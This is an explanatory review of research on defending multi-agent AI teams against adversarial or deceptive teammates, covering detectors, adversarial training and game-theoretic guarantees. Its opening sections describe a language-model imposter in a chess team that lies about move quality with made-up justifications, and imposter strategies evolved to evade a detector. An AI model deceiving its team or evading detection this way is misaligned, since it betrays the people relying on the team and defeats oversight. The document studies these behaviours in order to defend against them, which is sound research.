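# Do Defenses Against Adversarial Teammates Generalize to New Deceptive Strategies?

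## What would it mean for a defense to generalize?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, whether programs or robots, that act in a shared environment, often as a team with a common goal. An *adversarial teammate* is a team member that acts against that goal, openly or in secret, perhaps because someone has hijacked it or its training went wrong. Researchers defend teams mainly by exposing agents to adversaries during training or by adding a detector to identify the adversary. A defense *generalizes* if it also works against adversaries that weren't used to develop it.

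In a small, measurable example from chess, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, 2026) had four copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro jointly play one side against a chess engine. Every turn, the agents received four candidate moves of unequal quality, analyzed them, discussed them and voted. In some games, one agent was an imposter. It privately worked out how good its assigned move was, told the team the opposite with a made-up justification, then argued and voted for a weak move. It avoided the weakest move because supporting it would have been less believable. Honest teams finished with a median advantage of 198 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Teams with an imposter finished with a median deficit of 116, which grew to 284.5 when the imposter's tactics came from further rounds of automated search.

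A simple detector based on pairs of neighboring words had an F1 score of 0.99 on the first 178 imposter strategies. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of imposters caught; 1 is perfect.) On the next 62 strategies, which the search had tuned to evade detection, it scored 0.02. The size of the drop depends on the set-up. In the paper's main comparison, a classifier of the same type scored 0.41 on evolved strategies that were not in its training data, and one built on a small language model scored 0.62.

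### Agents, rewards and training

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions the agent tried more likely if they led to more reward. The usual goal is to maximize the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

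Opponents have conflicting rewards, so one gains what the other loses. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model of a cooperative team, in which each agent observes only part of the situation and picks its own action, but all teammates receive the same reward.

In *self-play* an agent trains against copies of itself, often older ones, so the opposition improves along with it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took simulated robots that had learned games such as sumo wrestling through at least 680 million steps of self-play. They froze these robots' policies and trained new opponents against them. Freezing matters a lot here. Once the defended agent (many papers call it the victim) stops changing, it is just another part of the attacker's environment:

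$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state $s$ and both players' actions, and the victim's action $a_\nu$ comes from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. Because that policy is fixed, the two-player game becomes a one-player problem, and the attacker can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, an attacker trained this way to play the blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

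### Saboteurs, weak players and open opponents

An incompetent teammate also lowers the team's reward, but by much less than an imposter does. When Le Mercier and colleagues replaced the imposter with a weak, honest chess player, the team lost 107 centipawns relative to an all-honest team of strong players. With the less evolved imposter, it lost 314. Agents can still confuse the two. After a warning that an imposter might be present, they accused the weak honest player.

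The right response also differs, since teammates should cover for a weak partner but may need to isolate a saboteur. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) raise this problem in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*. Ad hoc teamwork is the study of cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and researchers in the field have mostly assumed that every partner cooperates fully.

An open opponent is easier to defend against in one respect, because the defended agent never has reason to rely on it. A team whose members stop relying on each other loses the benefit of being a team. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. Some vulnerability to saboteurs is therefore inherent in cooperation, and no training method will remove it.

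Hidden attacks make the problem harder. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) models this situation ("Byzantine" is a computer-science term for components that may fail in arbitrary, even malicious ways). The team announces a joint action, and a hidden set of compromised agents replaces its own part of that action. The team then observes the announced action, the reward and the new public state, but not the action that took effect or which agents are compromised, so a poor reward could be due to sabotage or bad luck.

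The saboteur's aim may also be hidden. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) give every agent a secret type between 0 and 1. Agents of type 0 maximize the team's reward, and agents of type 1 minimize it. Agents with types in between pursue some other reward, so any damage they do to the team may be a side effect.

### Deception without a mind

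A *deceptive strategy* gives others false beliefs about an agent's aims or information. It is unclear whether software has beliefs or intentions in the human sense, so researchers have looked for definitions that don't depend on them.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) defines deception by its effects. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief in response and acts on that belief. The signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief differs from the sender's own. This definition excludes hallucination, where a language model produces a falsehood but gains nothing from anyone acting on it.

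The sender's "own belief" still needs a definition. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses definitions of belief and intention that refer only to behavior. In its example, one army chooses whether to defend or retreat, and a second army, which can't see how strong the first is, chooses whether to attack. Roughly, the second army believes the first is strong if the second acts as it would after learning that the first was strong.

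The chess imposter fits these definitions easily, but Gleave and colleagues' fallen robots fit them badly. Their attack does work through what the runner observes, since the runner won 99% of games when the experimenters hid the attacker's position from it. But it is hard to name a false belief that would make it reasonable for the runner to fall over. The attack seems to confuse the runner rather than deceive it, and evidence about confusion applies to deception only by analogy.

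### Three tests of a defense

The mildest of the usual tests is a *seed swap*. It replaces the training adversary with one from another run of the same procedure that differs only in its random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, ran this test on simulated walking robots whose movements an adversary disturbed. A robot trained with a single adversary scored high against it but very badly against adversaries from other seeds. They compare this to a robot that learns to walk east by pushing against a steady north wind, so that a south wind can topple it. Robots trained with three adversaries passed the same test.

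A *held-out test* uses adversaries of a different kind, made without reference to the defended agent. Lee and colleagues used battles from the video game StarCraft II to test WALL, an existing defense that had trained its team against an attack that pushes agents one after another into low-value actions. WALL often did well against new seeds of that attack, but its win rate dropped sharply against Lee and colleagues' own attack, which hides parts of the team from each other and substitutes actions that break coordination. Teams that had trained on the new attack also coped well with the older ones. This comparison is hardly neutral, since it comes from the paper that proposes training on the new attack as a rival defense.

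The hardest test in common use is the *fresh-adversary test*, in which researchers freeze the defended agent and train a new adversary against it. Gleave and colleagues gave their runner further training against the attacker that had beaten it, and that attacker's win rate fell to around 10%. When they used the same attack method on the retrained runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the old one had before the defense.

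Why does a pass on the seed swap say so little about a fresh adversary? Write $J(\pi, \rho)$ for the score of defended agent $\pi$ when it faces adversary $\rho$, and $D$ for the range of adversaries that the training procedure tends to produce. The seed swap estimates an average, while the fresh-adversary test tries to find a minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim D}\,[J(\pi, \rho)] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_{\rho} J(\pi, \rho)$$

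An adversary from another run learned to beat some other agent. If $\pi$ has a weakness of its own, that adversary will hit it only by accident, whereas a fresh adversary gets reward for finding it. (A *max-min policy* is one that makes the right-hand quantity as large as possible.)

Gleave and colleagues have evidence that searching for an opponent that exploits a policy's weaknesses does more harm than confronting the policy with unfamiliar behavior. They pitted their robots against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, behavior unlike anything in training. These opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the runner game, but they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout.

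If an agent fails on a seed swap, its worst case is at least as bad as that failure. Passing the fresh-adversary test is less conclusive, because the search for a winning adversary may have got stuck. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from the board game Go. Several intermediate versions of the defended program held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but a later adversary beat them all.

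The fresh-adversary test could seem unfair because it gives the attacker huge amounts of practice against a frozen copy of its target. Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed target is realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. That seems right for a product anyone can query, but a held-out test may be closer to the real threat when a saboteur meets its team only once.

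### How new is the adversary?

"Unseen" covers a wide range of novelty:

- A new random seed, with the same training recipe and the same aim.
- A variant of a known trick. *AutoRAS* (2026), a defense for systems of language-model agents, lost between 0.65 and 3.75 points on two benchmarks when it faced stronger versions of attack types it had trained on. The paper's conclusion is that the defense relies on general safeguards; the experiment supports that for variants, which is a narrower claim.
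- A new trick. Gleave and colleagues' first attacker made the runner fall without touching it. The one that beat the improved runner lay on the ground and tripped it up.
- A new objective. Kazari and Dán argue that a team prepared only for maximal damage can do poorly against a saboteur that wants something else.
- An adversary that adapts while others watch it. A chess imposter that takes part in the discussion can read every accusation and the reasons for it. In the experiments of Le Mercier and colleagues the tactics changed between rounds of search, and agents did not see the discussions of earlier turns, so even this work stops short of an imposter that adjusts mid-game.

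An attack that looks to people like a variant of an old trick may work as a new one against a program. Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program trained on earlier versions of an attack could still be defeated by versions whose differences looked subtle to human players and made the attacks no harder for humans to stop. Testing a defense against a freshly trained adversary also doesn't guarantee that it faces a new strategy, since the adversary may well rediscover an old trick.

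In an invented example, a defended agent scores 90 out of 100 against its training adversary, 60 against an adversary from another run, and 20 against a freshly trained one. Depending on which adversary it tested against, a paper could report, with correct measurements, that the defense nearly solves the problem, transfers in part, or fails. Even the 20 would be an improvement if an undefended agent scored 5 against an adversary trained specifically for it.

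### What researchers measure

Most papers on games report win rates, and papers on attacks often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. Both depend heavily on the attacker. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a high score may only mean that the adversary was weak.

For teams the natural measure is lost reward, and Kazari and Dán turn it into a scale of severity. They take a reference team that has learned only to cooperate. $V_{\max}$ is its expected return with no saboteur, $V_{\min}$ its return when the compromised agent does the most damage it can, and $V_\rho$ its return with saboteur $\rho$:

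$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V_\rho}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

Severity runs from 0 for a harmless saboteur to 1 for the most damaging one. The defense itself is measured by *regret*, which is the best return any team policy could have achieved against a given saboteur, minus the return the team achieved. A team that scores 60 when the best possible score was 62 has a regret of only 2, so it has defended well even if 60 looks poor. The model of hidden Byzantine attacks uses a stricter standard, the return a policy guarantees no matter what actions replace those of the compromised agents.

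Reward can also drop when nobody attacks. Warning the all-honest chess team that an imposter might be present cut its median advantage from 198 centipawns to 46.5.

Finally, a defense can be measured by how much compute an attacker needs to beat it. Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats it at some chosen rate, using no more compute per move than the program itself. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this figure, since an untried attack may need less. At a 50% win rate, the limit is never above the compute used to train the program, because a copy of the program would win half its games. Actual attacks have needed far less. Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained for under 3% of the steps their victims had needed. In Go, an attacker trained with under 5% of the defended program's compute won 81% of games at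 one search setting, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much before each move.

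## What can game theory guarantee against an unseen adversary?

Each test in the previous section covers only some adversaries. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can sometimes cover all of them with a single proof. The proof applies to two-player *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### A policy that is safe against everyone

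Let $J(\pi, \rho)$ again be the defended agent's average score when it uses policy $\pi$ and the adversary uses $\rho$. The adversary's score is $-J(\pi, \rho)$. Let $R$ be the class of policies open to the adversary. A *best response* to $\pi$ is a policy in $R$ that makes $J(\pi, \rho)$ as low as possible. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies $(\pi^*, \rho^*)$ that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone:

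$$J(\pi, \rho^*) \le J(\pi^*, \rho^*) \le J(\pi^*, \rho) \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and all } \rho \in R$$

In the same notation, a max-min policy solves $\max_\pi \min_{\rho \in R} J(\pi, \rho)$. In two-player zero-sum games, as Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, note, the two ideas coincide: at an equilibrium each player is using the policy with the best worst case. The score at equilibrium is the *value* of the game, $v$. If $\pi^*$ is a max-min policy, then for every adversary $\rho$ in the class

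$$J(\pi^*, \rho) \;\ge\; \min_{\rho' \in R} J(\pi^*, \rho') \;=\; v$$

This guarantee holds even if the agent has never met $\rho$ before. It also holds if the adversary knows $\pi^*$ in full, as long as the adversary can't predict the agent's random choices.

The guarantee also covers deception. In Liar's Dice, two players roll dice in secret and take turns making claims about all the dice on the table, until one challenges the other's last claim. An untried bluff is still a policy in $R$, so a max-min player still averages at least the value of the game against it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated that value for a version with two five-sided dice per player. They found that it is about 0.018 in favor of the player who starts, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

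The value can also be very bad for one player. In a small version of the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces, Rudolph and colleagues found a value of 1 for the first player, so the second player's max-min policy guarantees nothing better than losing every game.

*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v - \min_{\rho \in R} J(\pi, \rho)$$

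Exploitability, the gap between the game's value $v$ and a policy's worst-case score, is zero for a max-min policy. Papers compute it differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Rudolph and colleagues average it over the two seats, while *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) leaves out $v$ and reports the worst-case score with its sign reversed.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a missing move

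Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The max-min policy plays each move with probability 1/3, and it scores 0 on average against any opponent.

Now suppose the designers have only ever seen adversaries that play rock or paper. Their agent can still use all three moves, but rock is no use to it, since rock ties with rock and loses to paper. If it plays paper with probability $p$ and scissors otherwise, it scores

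$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1 \ \text{ against rock}, \qquad 1 - p \ \text{ against paper}$$

Raising $p$ increases the agent's payoff against rock and lowers it against paper, so its worst-case payoff is highest when the two payoffs are equal, at $p = 2/3$. The agent then earns 1/3 against rock, paper or any mixture of them.

An adversary that plays scissors reduces the agent's expected payoff to −2/3. The agent's exploitability was zero against the class of adversaries its designers considered, which played only rock and paper, and it would have passed any number of tests against new adversaries from that class. In the full game, its exploitability is 2/3.

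The designers could not have predicted this from their data. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a strategy that looks inferior could always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, rock looks like a mistake to someone who has seen only rock and paper, because they don't know about scissors, which beats paper and loses to rock.

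Even when the defender assumes the right class of adversaries, a safe strategy can score less than one tailored to the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move one-third of the time scores 0 on average against an opponent that always plays rock, while always playing paper would score 1. *Safe opponent exploitation* tries to gain some of that difference without giving up the guarantee. Playing a best response to a model of the opponent is risky because the response can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that uses its opponent's observed habits only to propose a counter-policy, then computes that policy's worst case in the original game before relying on it. This method requires a game small enough to solve exactly.

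In large games, even the safe starting point is approximate. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore weakens the guarantee by replacing the value of the game with the worst payoff that the agent's approximate equilibrium policy could receive.

### Why training misses the guarantee

Self-play can fail to find the max-min policy, even though the agent keeps facing an opponent that has adapted to it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, because each move is the best response to the one before. Each new policy beats the previous one but is no safer against other opponents.

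Balduzzi and colleagues trace this to the assumption, built into self-play, that an agent that beats its previous version has improved against everyone. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into two parts. In one, the difference in skill ratings determines the result, and self-play works well. In the other, an agent's losses to some opponents exactly offset its wins against others.

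Hidden information and simultaneous moves often produce cycles. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, which have neither. Go is such a game, yet Go programs trained by self-play have lost to adversarial policies. Czempin and Gleave (2022) note in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the convergence results require reinforcement learning to eventually reach a true best response, which may not happen in practice.

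Neural networks learn by small adjustments, so training can settle in a *local equilibrium*, where no small change helps either player but a large one would. Czempin and Gleave suggest that retraining an agent against a successful attacker may push it into another local equilibrium, where it resists that attacker but is still vulnerable to the next. This would explain what happened to Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, but it remains a conjecture.

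Sometimes the policy can't express the solution at all. An agent that always makes the same move in the same situation scores −1 in the worst case at rock-paper-scissors, however long it trains. Vinitsky and colleagues put the difference in two formulas, where $h(\theta, \omega)$ is the agent's score with policy $\theta$ against adversary $\omega$:

$$\max_{p} \min_{q} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p,\; \omega \sim q}\,[h(\theta, \omega)] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_{\theta} \min_{\omega} \; h(\theta, \omega)$$

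The problem on the left searches over probability distributions $p$ and $q$ on policies, and the one on the right searches over single policies. Game theory guarantees an equilibrium for the first, but much of the work on robust robots has tried to solve the second. Adding randomness to single policies doesn't necessarily make the two problems equivalent. Robot controllers typically add fresh noise at each step, and over many steps the noise cancels out. An adversary built that way can't choose north or south at random once and then blow a steady wind from that direction for the whole episode, so the robot never learns to expect a steady wind from either direction.

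The last obstacle is measuring how much a perfect attacker would gain. In a large game, a freshly trained attacker only approximates a best response, so its gain is a lower bound, as *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains.

### Adding best responses to a population

Although each policy in the rock-paper-scissors cycle is easy to beat, their average is the max-min policy. This suggests keeping old policies and mixing them. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a loop:

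1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play all the policies against each other and record the average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and choose a mixture of policies for each player, for example the small game's Nash equilibrium.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response to the other player's mixture, add it to the population, and return to step 2.

If the loop starts with only rock, the first best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the small game's equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best response to that is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one a third of the time. No response gains anything against that mix, so the loop ends.

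When the mixture is a Nash equilibrium and the best responses are exact, the method is an older algorithm called *double oracle*. If neither player's best response to the current mixture does better than the mixture itself, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game, even counting policies that were never added to the table. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach this point in a finite game, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round before then adds at least one new one.

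Double oracle's guarantee may come very late. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to $n - 1$. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should simply pick the highest number, but a best response is never more than one above the highest number in the population, so double oracle moves up by only one number at a time. Players can choose their number one binary digit at a time, so a game with about 20 steps has about a million numbers. From a random start, double oracle then needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

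Robustness does not build up gradually over the intermediate rounds of this game. A player that picks $m$ beats every lower number but loses by the largest possible margin to $m + 1$, so its exploitability stays at 2 until the climb to higher numbers ends.

Could a cleverer choice of mixture avoid this? Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that no rule can avoid it in every game if it looks only at scores inside the population. For any such rule there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every deterministic policy first. They instead judge a population $\Pi$ by the exploitability of its best mixture, measured against opponents from the full game:

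$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \text{expl}(\sigma)$$

Here $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of mixtures of policies in $\Pi$. Their method trains several candidate policies and adds the one that lowers this number most. In their experiments, it reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO, but its convergence proof still assumes exact best responses.

The original PSRO has done poorly on exact tests when its responses are learned. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with millions of distinct situations, and used it to compare learning methods over 7,000 training runs. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive with well-tuned versions of ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play, which have no comparable guarantee. In the small Hex game, it found an equilibrium on some random seeds but not on others. The comparison used only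 the original PSRO and stopped each run at 10 million steps, so later variants or longer training might do better. Still, the results suggest that a convergence proof is weak evidence about the policy that a realistic training budget produces.

An experiment by Lanctot and colleagues shows why exact tests matter. They compared PSRO in a small poker game with neural fictitious self-play, a method that trains responses to the average of past policies. PSRO scored better against a set of fixed opponents, but neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. Which method is more robust depends on whether the next opponent resembles the fixed ones or has trained to beat the policy it faces.

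### When the other player may be a friend

All of this assumed that the other player is an enemy. With a teammate the assumption itself can be the expensive mistake. Suppose an agent can rely on its teammate, which yields 10 if the teammate is honest and −20 if it is a saboteur, or work alone for a sure 4. If the chance of sabotage is $p$, trust pays when

$$10(1 - p) - 20p > 4, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < 0.2$$

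A max-min agent ignores $p$. Its worst case is −20 if it trusts and 4 if it doesn't, so it never trusts. As a result, it earns 6 less than it could in every game with an honest teammate. Randomizing between the two doesn't help, because any chance of trusting lowers the worst case. If only one teammate in a hundred is a saboteur, the max-min agent earns 4 per game, while one that always trusts would average 9.7.

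The answer changes if the agent minimizes its largest possible regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible score. If the agent trusts with probability $t$, its regret is $6(1 - t)$ with an honest teammate and $24t$ with a saboteur. The largest regret is smallest at $t = 0.2$, where it is 4.8 with either teammate. The agent therefore trusts 20% of the time, and it needs no estimate of how common saboteurs are.

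Another approach is to limit how hostile the teammate can be. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) treats the other player as a worst-case adversary with some probability and as a rational player pursuing its own interests otherwise. Liu and colleagues give the attacker a budget $\epsilon$, which is the probability that the hijacked agent follows the attacker at each step instead of its original, harmless policy. In the trust example, a budget of 0.1 makes the worst-case expected payoff from trusting $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$, so the max-min choice is now to trust. If the attacker actually has full control, trusting yields −20 instead of 7.

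Liu and colleagues prove that their training method converges to the most robust policy for a given attack budget $\epsilon$ when the attacker learns much faster than the defended agent. They also bound the damage an attacker can do to an undefended agent. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the agent's total discounted reward falls by at most $2\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 2 out of a possible 10. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because the maximum possible total is 100. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

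### Larger teams with a hidden saboteur

Larger teams have a coordination problem even when everyone knows who the adversary is. To be unpredictable as a group, teammates have to coordinate their random choices, which takes communication. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that with enough communication, the team acts as a single player and the two-player guarantee returns. Basilico and colleagues show that without this coordination, a team can lose a factor of up to $m^{n-2}$, where $m$ is the number of actions per player and $n$ is the number of players including the adversary.

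A hidden saboteur makes communication risky. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work out what a team can guarantee when the saboteurs know who the other saboteurs are but the loyal members don't. In one of their examples, one of $n$ players is secretly a saboteur. All the players pick 0 or 1 at the same time, and the team wins only if every choice matches, including the saboteur's.

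With five players, the team could win half its games if it knew the saboteur and coordinated without it. If the saboteur is hidden and the players can't talk, the team can guarantee a win rate of 1/16. Public discussion doesn't raise this rate, because the saboteur listens and then picks the less likely number. Private channels raise it to 1/6. The team uses them to imitate a trusted coordinator that sometimes tells one player to pick a different number from the others, in the hope that this player is the saboteur and will disobey.

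Their general result also relies on the coordinator. Loyal players report honestly to it and follow its advice. Saboteurs can lie, but they reveal themselves if they send a message that no loyal player could have sent. The game then reduces to a two-player zero-sum game between the coordinator and the saboteurs, which has a max-min solution. If more than half the players are loyal, cryptographic protocols can replace the coordinator.

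Game theory gives exact guarantees against deception in a game people play. In the five-player version of *The Resistance*, two hidden saboteurs try to spoil missions, and the loyal side can guarantee winning 30% of games whatever the saboteurs say or do. In the *Avalon* variant, one loyal player knows who the saboteurs are, but the saboteurs also win if they identify that player at the end. The loyal side can then guarantee winning two thirds of games. Carminati and colleagues expect optimal play to look more like a cryptographic protocol than a conversation, so these figures don't carry over to agents that argue in ordinary language.

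Unlike in two-player games, the guarantee also depends on which side reveals its policy first. If the saboteurs had to commit first, the loyal players could expose them by all announcing a long password that the saboteurs had no chance to learn. The team therefore has to assume that the saboteurs know its plan. In the worst case, a team that would always win if roles were public may win only one game in $n$ when there is a single hidden saboteur.

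### The adversaries outside the class

Every guarantee in this section applies only to the class $R$, which people choose. Vinitsky and colleagues note that for robots, an equilibrium bounds the worst case only under the specified set of disturbances. A max-min policy for *Avalon* covers every lie a saboteur could tell within the rules, but it guarantees nothing against a player who looks at the others' cards. The cryptographic protocols of Carminati and colleagues depend on a loyal majority.

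Enlarging the class covers more adversaries but can never raise the guarantee, because the guarantee is a minimum over the class. Adding scissors lowers the best guarantee in rock-paper-scissors from 1/3 to 0. In the trust example, raising the attacker's budget from 0.1 to 1 lowers the guarantee from 7 to 4, and the max-min agent stops cooperating. A class wide enough to include every way a teammate might deceive could easily have the same effect. Designers who want a useful team have to leave some adversaries out, and the theory gives them no way to predict which adversaries they will meet.

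## Does training against many opponents protect better than training against one?

In most experiments, agents trained against several adversaries cope better with unfamiliar ones than agents trained against one, though the gain is often small for the extra training required. Designers can't list every policy an adversary might use, so they use a learning algorithm to produce a few adversaries and hope that these represent the rest. In the hardest tests, attackers that kept training still beat agents trained against several adversaries.

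### How a fallen robot wins

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. An attacker got a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It could play unlimited games against its frozen victim but had no access to the victim's network. Nothing in this set-up rewarded strange behavior itself, but lying on the ground in a contorted position happened to win games.

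In sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found that the attackers pushed it further from its normal patterns than opponents moving at random did. The attack worked much better when the victim had more information to observe. The attackers won far less often in a version of sumo with four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24.

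Hiding the attacker from the victim stops this kind of attack, but it is a poor defense. A runner that could no longer see its opponent lost 78% of games to a normal blocker, up from 47%. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an independent re-implementation, reproduced the main attack on the runner with a 71% win rate, and hiding the attacker worked there too. In the other games, hiding the attacker made the victims much worse against every opponent. The paper attributes the difference between the two projects' results to how each filled in the hidden positions.

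### Retraining against one attacker

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in two ways. One copy faced only the attacker, while another faced the attacker in some games and a normal blocker in others. Both learned to beat the attacker, but the first lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The second kept most of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 48% to 57%.

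Newly trained attackers beat both copies. They also beat the original runner, so they had found a second weakness that existed before the retraining.

This result also gives some reason for hope, because the new attackers had to trip the runner physically, which suggests that retraining had made the runner harder to confuse. If a game allows only a limited number of tricks, enough rounds of attack and retraining might cover them all. Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing pool of opponents for this reason.

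### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on simulated walking robots. Their adversaries are not separate players with bodies. An adversary sees what the robot sees and adds a small push to each of the robot's actions, up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. With $n$ adversaries, the training problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\phi_1} \cdots \min_{\phi_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim U(1,n)} \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\; a_t + \alpha\, \bar a^{\,i}_t) \Big]$$

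where $\theta$ stands for the robot's policy, $\phi_i$ for adversary $i$'s policy, $a_t$ for the robot's action, $\bar a^{\,i}_t$ for the adversary's push and $\alpha$ for its strength. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give the robot and all $n$ adversaries random starting networks.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one adversary, each with equal probability, and let it push for the whole episode.
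3. After a batch of episodes, update the robot on all of them and each adversary only on its own. An adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The formula doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, but they start from different random networks. Once the robot has learned to cancel one kind of push, the other adversaries gain more by pushing another way. The robot has no memory, so it can't identify which adversary it is facing and has to walk in a way that copes with all of them.

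Besides swapping adversaries between training runs, Vinitsky and colleagues tested the robots on eight held-out tasks with no adversary, in which some of the robot's body parts had unusually high or low friction. The table gives the mean reward over ten training runs for three robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The last column is for robots trained without an adversary in simulations with randomly varied mass and friction, a method called *domain randomization*.

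| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Randomized physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training the hopper against three adversaries instead of one raised its average reward by 75%. For the ant, the same change raised the average reward by only 2%, and training against five adversaries did no better than training against one. The tasks vary so much in difficulty that the paper gives no error bars for these averages, so the ant's gain could easily be noise.

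Vinitsky and colleagues also trained hoppers with up to eleven adversaries. Performance on the held-out tasks rose with up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They held the total number of training steps constant, so they guess that each adversary gets less practice as the population grows, and that the hopper then spends its time beating undertrained adversaries. They didn't test this guess directly.

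Randomized physics did best on two robots but very badly on the half-cheetah, which learned to walk well at low friction and badly at other levels. With a better-chosen range of friction, randomization did best on the half-cheetah too. Designers who know what will vary may therefore do better to randomize it themselves than to train against an adversary. Adversaries are more useful when designers don't know what will vary, as is usual with a deceptive opponent.

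These tests show that robustness can carry over to conditions no adversary produced. But neither friction nor a swapped adversary adapts to the robot being tested, and the experiments don't include a newly trained adversary.

### Fresh attackers against a population

Czempin and Gleave ran the fresh-adversary test in two small games. They trained one agent against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random seeds, alternating between updating the agent and updating the opponents. Each opponent got as many training steps as the agent, whatever the population size, so training took $n + 1$ times as many steps in total as the agent's own training. The fresh attackers then trained for up to twice as long as the agent had.

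In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Ordinary self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, but an attacker needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Training against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents made attacks slower, though the trend was noisy and adding opponents helped less as the population grew. An attacker needed almost twice as many steps against an agent trained with 80 opponents as against a self-play agent.

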